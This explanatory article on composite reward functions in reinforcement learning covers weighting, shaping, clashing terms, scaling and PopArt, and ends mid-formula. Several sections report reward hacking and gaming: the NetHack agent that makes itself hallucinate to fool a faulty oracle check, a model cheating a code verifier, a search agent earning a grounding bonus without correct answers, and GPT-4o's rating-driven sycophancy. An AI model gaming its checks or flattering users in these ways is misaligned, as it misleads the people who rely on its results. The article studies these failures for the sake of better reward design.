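# Composite reward functions: how reward terms conflict and how reward shaping changes learning speed

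## What is a composite reward function, and why do designers build one?

A composite reward function combines several separately designed scores into the single number that a reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise. In reinforcement learning, software learns to make a series of decisions through trial and error, with numerical feedback in place of worked examples. The software controlling a car might gain points for progress and lose points for collisions, hard braking and wasted fuel. Its designer has to combine these scores into one number, usually by multiplying each by a constant and adding the results.

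At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings (where the car is, how fast it is moving, what is nearby) and picks an *action*. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that can be negative. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task, ending in success, failure or a time limit, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Most tasks involve some chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. Murphy's (2024) textbook-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the highest return on average.

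The agent maximises the total reward over all steps, not the reward at each step. A car that stops at a red light makes no progress for half a minute, so a policy that took the best immediate reward at every step would drive straight through. Most of the difficulty is in learning to accept a bad step now for the sake of later ones.

Many algorithms also shrink rewards that arrive late. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. Murphy illustrates it with a corridor of three squares between two exits, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. For an agent on the middle square with γ = 1, going down and going up are both worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn round and reach the bottom exit later. With γ = 0.9, going down is worth 0.9 and going up first is worth only 0.73, so the shorter path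 is better. With γ = 0, both are worth nothing, since neither gives an immediate reward. For tasks that end, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, regard the undiscounted sum of rewards as the correct statement of the problem and discounting as a device that helps the algorithms learn.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a yard. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Every step, including the last, subtracts k, and a crash subtracts a further c. A safe route takes 10 steps, while a short route takes 6 but has a 10% chance of a crash on the sixth. The robot can also crash in a single step by going over a drop beside the start. Episodes end at the goal, at a crash or after 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

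On the short route, the robot delivers nine times in ten, which adds 9 to its expected return. Crashes subtract 0.1c on average, and the robot receives six step penalties whether it delivers or crashes. The table gives the expected return of four simple policies, first as a formula and then for a small and a large step penalty.

| Policy | Expected return | k = 0.1, c = 10 | k = 1, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
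| Take the safe route | 10 − 10k | 9 | 0 |
| Take the short route | 9 − 0.1c − 6k | 7.4 | 2 |
| Stand still until time runs out | −100k | −10 | −100 |
| Go over the drop at once | −k − c | −10.1 | −11 |

The safe route is best when the step penalty k is small, but the short route is best when k is large, even though the yard, the robot and the odds of a crash are the same. A robot on the safe route and a robot standing still both receive −k for each of the first nine steps, so their rewards don't differ until the tenth.

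### The weighted sum

The usual recipe for a composite reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a *reward term* and each w is the *weight* on that term. For the robot, r₁ is 1 on arrival, r₂ is −1 on every step and r₃ is −1 on a crash, with weights 10, k and c. *Composite reward* is a slightly wider notion than this formula. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, allow any rule that turns a set of measured components and some parameters into one number. But the weighted sum is what designers mostly use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as the typical choice in that field, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it out for driving with four terms: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The review sets this beside the even simpler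 practice of adding the four with no weights at all, which amounts to giving safety the same weight as progress.

Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the return of a whole episode splits into the same terms as the reward of a single step. The short route's expected return is 10 × 0.9, plus k × (−6), plus c × (−0.1), so a designer can see how much each term contributes. The agent normally can't, because in the standard arrangement that Nauman and colleagues describe, the learning algorithm receives only the total. At k = 0.1, taking ten extra steps lowers the robot's expected return by 1, and so does a 10% risk of a crash at c = 10, so the total doesn't show whether the loss came from delay or from crash risk.

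Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. Doubling all the weights doubles every return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this fact to reduce n weights to n − 1 free choices. For the robot, designers can fix the value of a delivery at 10 and choose only k and c.

Shi and Knox give several reasons for adding terms rather than combining them in other ways. They repeat Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally expressive enough, since any nonlinear function or threshold can go inside a term. They also point out that a linear reward is easy to interpret. However, a sum is poorly suited to requiring that two conditions both hold. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver whose success means reaching the destination without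 a collision. A sum rewards the arrival and penalizes the collision separately, so a large enough reward for arriving can outweigh the penalty for colliding.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes the same weakness in a reward made of correctness plus a bonus for grounding, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and extra actions. This reward produced better behaviour than correctness alone, but the model earned the grounding bonus whether or not its answer was right, which made the sum "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". A designer can fix this with a single term that gives a reward only when the answer is both correct and grounded. That is consistent with the argument from 2000, but the designer has to notice that the two conditions must be met together.

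### Why one term is rarely enough

The simplest reason to use several reward terms is that people want several things. Knox and colleagues list what a good drive involves: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. If a designer leaves one of these out, the agent has no reason to give up any other reward for it. A car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may well learn to accelerate and brake violently, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

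The right reward terms also depend on the task. The motion-planning survey notes that parking depends mostly on the car's final position and heading, racing on lap time, and merging into traffic more on safety and interaction with other drivers. It also warns against adding too many terms, since each one makes the weights harder to tune and may give the agent a conflicting signal.

A single goal sometimes needs more than one measurement. For example, a designer might score a car's progress as the fraction of the route it covers. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the others. Both average 0.5, but most commuters would much prefer the second. A designer who agrees might add a separate reward term for arriving.

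When a reward function has several terms, their weights act as exchange rates. Shi and Knox suggest measuring trip time in seconds, cost in dollars and collisions through peak acceleration or jerk, and these units have no natural conversion. Even obeying the law is hard to measure in a single unit, as Knox and colleagues observe, because the penalties include fines, hours lost in court and possibly time in prison. Designers set these conversions when they choose weights, whether or not they think about them. With k = 0.1 and c = 10, the delivery robot's designer has made one crash as bad as 100 steps of delay.

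Designers also add terms because success may be too rare to learn from. An agent that learns by trial and error has to stumble on a good outcome before it can repeat it. If the robot picks one of four directions at random at each step, its chance of walking the ten-step safe route without a wrong move is one in 4¹⁰, about one in a million. Routes with detours can also succeed, which improves the odds somewhat, but many attempts will end early because the robot falls down the drop beside the start.

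*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a simple task in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 on every step until the string matches a target. For n above 40, standard algorithms are bound to fail because they never experience any reward other than −1. There are over a trillion strings of 40 bits, and the reward doesn't indicate whether the agent is getting closer to the target.

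A reward that is zero on almost every step is *sparse*, and a reward that gives information on most steps is *dense*. The constant −1 in the bit-flipping task is effectively sparse, because the agent receives it whatever it does. The robot's step cost has the same problem. It makes slow deliveries worse than fast ones, which does not help a robot that has never delivered anything. The standard remedy is to add a more informative term, such as a count of the bits that still differ from the target. (*Hindsight Experience Replay* instead proposes replaying a failed attempt as though the state it ended in had been the goal.) Designers have the same reason to add an informative term for driving. Much of a trip's value arrives at its end, so after an hour's drive it is hard to work out which of many thousands of small decisions deserve the credit.

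### Task reward and shaping reward

These two reasons produce two different sorts of term. *Task reward* measures outcomes that the designer wants for their own sake. *Shaping reward* guides learning, and the designer would not care about the behaviour it rewards if the agent already knew what to do. The word "shaping" comes from animal training. B. F. Skinner fed a pigeon first for turning towards a spot, then for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. He stopped rewarding each stage once the bird had passed it, whereas a fixed weighted sum keeps rewarding the earlier stages.

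In Murphy's notation, the agent learns from r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the shaping. His example is a footballer that earns a little extra for touching the ball. It may learn to repeatedly touch the ball and step away instead of playing the match. The delivery robot can behave similarly. If k = 0.1 and c = 10, and the robot gets a bonus of 1 for every step forward along the safe route but no penalty for stepping back, walking straight to the goal earns 9 plus 10 in bonuses, or 19 in total. But a robot that shuffles forwards and backwards for 90 steps and then walks to the goal, arriving on step 100, collects 55 in bonuses. It also earns 10 for the delivery and loses 10 for its steps, so its total is 55 even though its task return has fallen from 9 to 0.

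A trade between two task terms is different. At k = 1, a robot that switches from the safe route to the short one accepts crashes in return for speed, and its task return rises from 0 to 2. If the weights are right, this is a good trade. Knox and colleagues note that a reward for saving petrol could in principle discourage a car from accelerating to avoid a collision, but that with a correct weight on petrol this would hardly ever happen, because avoiding the collision is worth much more. When an agent optimises a task reward, the designer may lose some of one good thing, but only in return for a larger amount of another, whereas the designer gets nothing in return when an agent gains shaping reward by doing worse at the task.

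That argument depends heavily on the weights being correct. The guarantee is true by definition, since more task reward is better if the reward expresses exactly what people value. If the weight on petrol is wrong, the car may well hesitate in front of the lorry. Shaping isn't always harmful, either. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one family of shaping rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

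It can be hard to tell whether a term is shaping or part of the true objective. Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear when nobody has written down the true objective, and nobody has for driving. They class a reward for staying near the centre of the lane as shaping, because it is a rule of thumb about how to drive well. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), however, uses closeness to the centreline as one of its two measures of progress. Shi and Knox offer a helpful test, which is to ask repeatedly why each objective matters. People avoid traffic to save time and toll roads to save money, so the reward should include time and money, not traffic and tolls. Presumably people keep to the middle of the lane to avoid hitting anything, and a car should leave it to get round a parked van, so by this test the lane term is shaping.

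The robot's step cost, k, could be either part of the task reward or a shaping term. If customers are waiting, or the battery is expensive, then k is part of the task reward and ought to reflect how much harm each step of delay does. If the designer added it only to discourage wasted steps during training, it is shaping. The *task metric*, the measure people use to judge the finished robot, might then be just the share of parcels that arrive. The safe route delivers all of them and the short route delivers 90%. At k = 1, the short route earns the higher return, even though it loses one parcel in ten and the task metric doesn't count speed.

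## How can reward terms that each make sense work against each other?

Reward terms can conflict in four ways. Two genuine goals may compete, as speed and safety do in the robot's yard. A shaping reward may lead the agent away from the task. Two terms may count the same outcome, giving it more weight than intended. Finally, two rewards that are harmless separately may cause harm when combined, which is the hardest case to explain. Designers need to know which conflict they have, because better weights can balance competing goals but can't fix a faulty measure of success.

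### Two goals that compete

The delivery robot's short route saves four steps, which are worth 4k. In exchange, the robot accepts a 10% chance of a crash. A crash costs it the penalty c and also the delivery it would have made, worth 10. The short route is therefore better when

4k > 0.1 × (10 + c), which means k > 0.25 + 0.025c.

Comparing the two expected returns, 10 − 10k and 9 − 6k − 0.1c, gives the same condition. With c = 10, the robot switches at k = 0.5.

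| Step penalty k, with c = 10 | Safe route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Suppose the designer thinks deliveries are too slow and gradually raises the step penalty k. Deliveries get no faster until k passes 0.5, because the robot keeps taking the ten-step safe route. Just above 0.5, it switches routes and begins to crash on one run in ten, even though the crash penalty c hasn't changed. To keep the robot on the safe route, the designer has to hold c above 40k − 10, which is 14 at k = 0.6 and 30 at k = 1.

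The switch is justified if each step of delay really causes 0.6 units of harm, but it is a mistake if the designer chose 0.6 only to hurry the robot.

When goals compete, a plain sum of their rewards also ignores balance, since scores of 9 and 1 add up to the same total as 5 and 5. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with two rewards that were anti-correlated in the original language model, so answers that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Models trained on the plain sum often ended up with one reward much higher than the other. Transforming each reward before adding, so that the sum behaved more like a requirement to satisfy both, brought the two scores closer together.

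Goals can also seem to compete more than they do, because the agent gets stuck while learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) subtracted a penalty for large actions from the reward in 15 simulated control tasks, with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. The penalty hardly matters for balancing a pole on a cart, since good balancing needs only small movements. In several harder tasks, such as making a simulated figure run, a standard algorithm with the full penalty did not learn the task at all. Most of the reward it collected came from keeping its actions small.

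The researchers then trained a second set of agents on the task reward alone before switching them to the full sum. With the same weights on the reward terms, these agents did at least as well on the task as the first set in nearly all cases, and they also earned more total reward in the tasks where the penalty had interfered. The first agents had therefore failed to find a better policy that was available under the same reward. This differs from the delivery robot at k = 0.6, where the best policy itself takes the dangerous route.

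Freitag and colleagues also simulated a mobile robot with a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and further terms for holding a set speed, moving smoothly and staying near a planned path. Higher task success came with lower scores on the other terms, even for agents that had learned the task first. The terms probably did conflict to some extent. The experiments used four random seeds per setting and no physical robots, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

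### Shaping that opposes the task

Designers usually add a shaping reward with a typical situation in mind, and it can cause problems in other situations. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping rewards. One of these rewards penalized lane changes, which is reasonable on an empty motorway but also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. In another paper, on a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

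Even a small bonus for stepping forward can reward the wrong behavior. The delivery robot gains by shuffling back and forth whenever the bonus exceeds 2k, the penalty for the two steps. At k = 0.1, that threshold is 0.2, one fiftieth of the reward for a delivery.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a three-state example to prove that a reward function which slightly confuses a means with an end can produce the worst possible behaviour. The agent receives 0 in the first state and has a small chance ε of leaving it at each step. It then passes through a second state, where it receives −1, and reaches a third, where it receives a large reward M before the cycle begins again. The second state is worth visiting only because it leads to the third, but the confused reward function can make the agent stay in the second state forever.

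Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The agent spends about 98% of its time waiting, so the full cycle earns an average of 0.97 per step. If we add a bonus of 2 for being in the second state, as encouragement, that state earns −1 + 2 = 1 per step, while the full cycle averages 0.99 with the bonus included. The agent now earns more by staying in the second state, where its true reward falls from 0.97 to −1 per step. Although the bonus is only a fiftieth of the prize, the agent can collect it on every step and can reach the prize only about once every hundred steps.

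### Counting one outcome twice

Reward terms written by different people, or by one person on different days, can easily count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, so a dented bumper counts under both. Neither penalty can simply be deleted, because only the collision penalty covers injuries to people and only the repair penalty covers wear from rough driving.

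A collision penalty can overlap with a general repair penalty because both count repairs to the car. One solution is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, and then drop the last part. An overlap may not be a flaw, but the designer should investigate it.

In the yard, an overlap of 0.2 is enough to change the route. Suppose the delay penalty is 0.4 per step, including 0.2 for the battery. Under this intended reward, the safe route returns 6.0 and the short route returns 5.6. If a colleague adds a separate battery penalty of 0.2 per step, k rises to 0.6 and the robot takes the short route, even though it returns 0.4 less under the intended reward. Double counting can also make a robot too cautious. If the correct values are k = 0.6 and c = 10, the short route is better. But if 5 of that crash penalty is for repairs and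 somebody adds the repair penalty again, c becomes 15, the short route's return falls to 3.9, and the robot takes the safe route.

Some overlaps between reward terms are deliberate. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained a language model to answer questions by searching, with one penalty based on the number of tool calls and another for repeating similar queries. A duplicate search incurs both penalties. This makes sense because a duplicate is more wasteful than a search that finds something new, provided the designer chose the two weights with their total in mind rather than separately.

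### Harmless alone, harmful together: the NetHack experiment

The best-known example of rewards that cause problems only when combined comes from NetHack, a difficult computer game set in a dungeon that is different every time. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two rewards.

The first reward term comes from the game and is extremely sparse. In a benchmark problem called the oracle task, the agent receives 50 when it finds the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and nothing before that.

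The second came from Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. NetHack displays short messages on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers gave Llama 2 half a million pairs of these messages and asked which message in each pair suggested better play. They then trained a reward function to reproduce its preferences. Llama 2 never played the game, and judged the messages from what it had learned about NetHack in training.

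To stop the agent from collecting the same message repeatedly, the researchers divided the reward by the cube of the number of times that message had appeared in the episode. They removed this division in a separate test where the aim was a high game score. The agent then endlessly tried to interact with armour and weapons that it had no action for using, a typical case of shaping working against the task.

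Agents that learned only from the message reward played much as a careful human would. They fought monsters, gained experience and stayed alive longer than agents that learned from the game score, and they even scored higher. But they did not find the oracle. Agents that learned only from the oracle reward didn't find it either, and they learned nothing useful because they never received the reward. Agents that learned from the sum of the two rewards, with a weight of 10 on the oracle reward and 0.1 on the message reward, succeeded in about 30% of episodes. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

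This agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent waited for another monster to approach and, instead of fighting as it normally would, tried to survive beside it without attacking. Eventually the monster looked like the oracle. The benchmark checked only whether a character that looked like the oracle was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

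Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the instructions to Llama 2. The new version asked for a summary of each message instead of an analysis, told the model to comment on uncertainty, and made a few other small changes. The meaning was nearly the same, but an agent that learned from the resulting reward, again added to the oracle reward, went down through the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. On the broader task of maximizing the game score, where many styles of play can do well, the rewording made no significant difference.

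### Was the sum at fault?

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition* because each reward leads to acceptable behaviour when an agent optimizes it alone, but the combination leads to behaviour that defeats the purpose. This accurately describes the four results, but adding the rewards together explains less of the problem than the term implies.

The strongest evidence that adding the rewards was not enough to produce the trick comes from a further experiment with a repaired success check. In this version, named *oracle-sober*, success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. The agent still received the sum of the same two kinds of reward. It learned to do the real task, although it succeeded less often than it had "solved" the original version.

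The trick also earned its reward entirely from the faulty check, because the message reward gave no reward for standing beside a false oracle. The fault was already there when agents learned from the oracle reward alone. That reward seemed safe only because those agents were too incompetent to find the fault, so calling their behaviour aligned is generous.

An agent has to survive for a long time and win a fight before it can eat a yellow mold, and it learned to do this from the message reward. That reward function also gave some of its highest values to messages about whether to eat a corpse. This could plausibly have led the agent towards the trick, though the researchers don't claim that it did.

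A version of the yard shows the same mechanism. Suppose a delivery counts when the robot has a small electronic tag within reach. A robot that can't grip has to travel to the tag. The designer adds a bonus for learning to grip, a sensible skill for a robot that carries parcels. If the tag's base is loose and a cord runs from it to the start, a robot that can grip might pull the tag towards itself in three steps. At k = 0.1 that earns 9.7, while the safe route earns 9, so the delivery reward favours cheating with the skill that the grip bonus taught.

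Unlike speed and safety, which compete, the two NetHack rewards helped each other. Changing their weights would not have separated real success from false success. With too little weight on the messages, the agent would have gone back to learning nothing.

However, the faulty check can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with the reworded instructions faced the same fault and didn't exploit it. Both agents could fight and survive, and both could earn a reward of 50 by either path. A small difference in the helper reward seems to have decided which path each agent discovered first. The sum of the rewards therefore affected learning by making the trick reachable and one solution easier to find than the other, but it wasn't the reason a false oracle earned 50.

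To separate these explanations more cleanly, researchers could train an agent on the message reward until it played well, then remove that reward and continue with the faulty oracle reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, then skill and a faulty oracle reward would be enough to cause hallucination, and summing the rewards would be only one way to produce that skill. I expect this result, but the existing experiments don't establish it. A later section discusses whether greater skill generally makes reward errors worse.

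### Later cases in language models

Several combinations of rewards failed in experiments from 2025 and 2026, but in each case at least one of the rewards already had a problem on its own.

Verma's search agent is close to an example of this. It learned from the summed reward described earlier, which gave credit for grounding whether or not the answer was right. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the model was running out of space for its answers and doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

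Verma's run trained on correctness alone also collapsed. The model made far too many tool calls, and he stopped the run at around step 600. A run with an ungated sum of the terms lasted longer, though its performance declined. The extra terms seem to have prevented one failure and introduced another. These results come from one author's small-scale work, so they are better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it does.

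Smaller weights on the behavioural terms limit how much correctness the best policy for the sum can give up. Suppose the weighted behavioural terms together can differ by at most B between any two policies. A policy that gives up more than B of expected correctness, compared with the most correct policy available, can't make up the loss, so the best policy gives up at most B. Smaller weights make B smaller, so Verma goes a little too far in arguing that the fault lies in the structure of the sum and that new weights would only move it somewhere else. But smaller weights also give the model less reason to learn the behaviours, and the bound applies only to the best policy, which training may not reach.

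*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared adding two rewards with multiplying them. A verifier checked whether a program was correct, and a second model, the discriminator, scored how closely it resembled human work. When writing code for Countdown, a number puzzle, the language model easily learned to cheat the verifier, but the discriminator easily detected the cheating. Multiplying the rewards brought the total down to zero when cheating was detected, whereas adding them meant a cheating program could keep its reward from the verifier.

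Suppose a cheating program scores 1 for correctness and 0 for resemblance, while an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and always scores 0.5 for resemblance. Cheating earns more if the two scores are added (1 against an average of 0.9), but less if they are multiplied (0 against an average of 0.2). How the terms are combined can therefore determine whether cheating earns the higher reward, even though a weakness in the verifier made the cheating possible.

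The same paper found hardly any difference between adding and multiplying the reward terms on a bug-fixing task. Human repairs usually make small edits, so the resemblance reward already encouraged the kind of repair the researchers wanted. Adding terms is much safer when they encourage the same behavior. A reward for short answers can conflict with a reward for correct ones, because a model can earn it with a short, wrong answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the common safeguard of giving the length reward only when the answer is correct.

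A case from a deployed product is harder to interpret. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

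That sounds like misalignment by composition, but OpenAI also acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical essay on the episode, emphasises this more and criticises OpenAI for not promising to stop using binary ratings as a reward. On that reading, the ratings rewarded the wrong thing from the start, and the main signal had to compensate for them. OpenAI's tests can't settle which explanation is right. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so those results don't show that each change was harmless.

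## Why do weights not show how much each term matters?

A reward term's effect on the return depends on how often it applies as well as on its weight. The delivery robot loses 0.1 on every step and gains 10 only once, for the delivery. Although the delivery reward is a hundred times the step penalty, a robot that delivers on the hundredth step has lost 10 in penalties and ends with a return of 0.

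A weight multiplies a measurement, which may be large or small and may count once in an episode or on every step. It also matters how much the agent can change the measurement. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps regardless of the robot's behaviour, the step cost would subtract 10 from the return of every policy and wouldn't affect which one was best. A term's influence on the choice between two policies, A and B, is therefore

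wᵢ × (expected total of rᵢ under A − expected total of rᵢ under B).

The table applies this to the robot, with k = 0.1 and c = 10.

| Reward term | Weight | Safe route minus short route | Safe route minus standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | +1.0 | +10 |
| Step cost | 0.1 | −0.4 | +9 |
| Crash | 10 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Total | | +1.6 | +19 |

When the alternative is standing still, the step cost matters almost as much as the delivery. The crash penalty doesn't matter, despite its weight of 10, because neither policy crashes. When the alternative is the short route, the crash penalty matters more than the step cost. A term's influence depends on which policies the designer compares, so no single number can express it.

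Training logs usually report how much each term added to the return, but this doesn't measure how much the term matters either. At k = 0.4, a robot on the safe route never crashes, so the crash term adds nothing to its return of 6.0. But if the designer deleted that term, the short route would return 6.6 and the robot would switch to it. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot whose penalties for orientation and height shrank almost to zero because it had learned to hold a stable posture.

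In the same work, the score rose without better behaviour. Runs with weights of 7.0 and 3.5 on the tracking rewards, which the robot earned by following commands, reached a total of about 155, while earlier runs with weights of 5.0 and 2.5 reached about 116. Dividing each tracking reward by its weight gave about 0.88 in both cases, so the robots tracked about equally well and most of the apparent improvement came from the larger weights.

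### The best policy and the learning process

Weights affect both which policy is best and how easily an agent learns. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes only how easily the agent learns. The safe route is still best, but a neural network that predicts returns now has to output 900 for it instead of 9.

Such a network compares each prediction with a target and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The size of the adjustment depends on the error and on a *step size* that the designer chooses. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show that in ordinary gradient descent the adjustments to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets, but the adjustments to earlier layers grow with the square of the targets, because the formula for an earlier layer multiplies the error by the last layer's parameters, and both grow with the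 targets. Multiplying every reward by 100 therefore makes the adjustments to earlier layers 10,000 times larger.

Very large adjustments can ruin what the network has already learned. A smaller step size would help, but to choose it the designer has to know the size of the returns in advance, and returns change as the policy improves. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) shows that the effect of a weight depends on the step size. In its tests of a weighted sum, a weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but performance dropped to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 held up at the largest step sizes but did worse at the smallest.

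Rescaling one term changes both the balance between the terms and the learning process. Raising k from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the short route best and also changes every return the network has to predict.

An agent can also learn only from differences in reward that it has experienced. Until the robot makes its first delivery, the delivery reward is always zero, so raising its weight from 10 to 10,000 has no effect on learning. Meanwhile, the step cost and the crash penalty already shape the robot's behaviour. A term with a small weight can therefore dominate early training even if it would hardly affect the choice between two finished policies.

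The weights that work best also depend on the learning algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025) compares two algorithms that trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk. With a reward tuned for PPO, a widely used algorithm, PPO produced a natural gait but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements. The researchers strengthened the penalties until FastTD3 produced a good gait, but with the new reward PPO learned slowly and its gait was too slow. The best policy for a reward doesn't depend on the algorithm if the discount factor is the same, so the tuned weights must have partly compensated for how each algorithm learns. Weights copied from another project may therefore not work with different software.

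### Clipping

Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in 2015, a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so no single step size would have suited both games. DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

Clipping changes the task because an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises roughly how often it is rewarded. In Ms. Pac-Man, it has no reason to prefer eating a ghost to eating a pellet. If we clip the delivery robot's rewards at k = 0.1 and c = 10, the step that completes a delivery earns 1 instead of 9.9, and the step that ends in a crash earns −1 instead of −10.1. The safe route now returns 0.1 and the short, risky route returns 0.3, so the robot should take the risky one. The designer made a crash about as bad as 100 steps of delay, but clipping makes it only about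 as bad as 10.

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping still works well in Atari because collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy in many of the games. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that clipping can even help. In Time Pilot, an agent that learned from the true rewards quickly shot a mothership to reach the next level, which earned many points at once. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so they learned mainly from rewards within the next dozen seconds or so, and the distortion from clipping happened to compensate for this short horizon.

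Compressing large values is a milder remedy than clipping them, because a large reward still counts for more than a small one. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this became the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards in Atari, and several large agents used it. But *Return-based Scaling* points out that compression shifts the emphasis of learning, because it makes large errors count for less and leaves small ones unchanged.

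### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed leaving the rewards alone and rescaling what the network has to predict. Their method, PopArt, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets. A target Y is the reward the agent has just received plus its discounted estimate of what will follow. After each new target, PopArt updates

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

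σ² = ν − μ²

where ν tracks the average squared target and β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimates move. The network then learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ, which stays at a manageable size. With β = 0.0001, for example, it always lies between −100 and 100, however large the rewards are.

To recover a prediction in the original units, PopArt computes σ(w·h + b) + μ, where h is the output of the earlier layers and w and b are the parameters of the last layer. If PopArt changed only μ and σ, every prediction would change, including the correct ones. It therefore corrects the last layer at the same time:

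w ← (σ_old / σ_new) w

b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new

Suppose μ is 5, σ is 2 and the network's normalised output for some state is 2, so its prediction is 2 × 2 + 5 = 9. If new targets move μ to 6 and σ to 4, the correction changes the normalised output to (2 × 2 + 5 − 6)/4 = 0.75, so the prediction is still 4 × 0.75 + 6 = 9. The network learns from the new target only after this correction.

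The researchers tested the correction by training a small network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into decimal, with 65,535 appearing once in every thousand examples. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to stay stable when the huge number appeared, so it barely improved between appearances. Rescaling without the correction was faster, but each huge number disturbed the predictions for the small ones. PopArt, which combines rescaling with the correction, avoided both problems.

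PopArt also made the size of the network's updates much more uniform across 57 Atari games. The typical size varied by a factor of more than a million with the original rewards and almost 10,000 with clipped ones. With PopArt, it was roughly between 1 and 20 in 95% of the games. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 games, and its agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. But the median improvement was only 0.4%, and performance was much worse in some games.

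The benefit was much clearer when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent reached a median of 101% of human performance on unclipped rewards, while the same system without PopArt stayed close to 0%. With clipped rewards, the median was 110% with PopArt and barely 60% without it.

PopArt does not repair badly chosen weights. If the designer has set k to 0.6 by mistake, it only helps the robot's network to learn the value of the dangerous route. A designer might be tempted to normalise each reward term separately, but this changes the task, because it gives the terms an equal standing that nobody chose. The result would also depend on what the robot currently does. A robot that has almost stopped crashing receives a crash penalty that hardly varies, and dividing by that small variation would make the penalty enormous.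 (Language models trained on several rewards raise the same issue, which a later section covers.)

### Preferences that ignore scale

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weights with limits on how far each objective may change the policy at each update. In this method, called MO-MPO, the designer sets the limit for objective k, written εₖ, as a maximum KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

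MO-MPO learns a separate estimate Qₖ of the future reward for each objective. From the current policy it then works out an improved set of action probabilities for that objective alone:

qₖ(action) ∝ π_old(action) × exp(Qₖ(action) / ηₖ)

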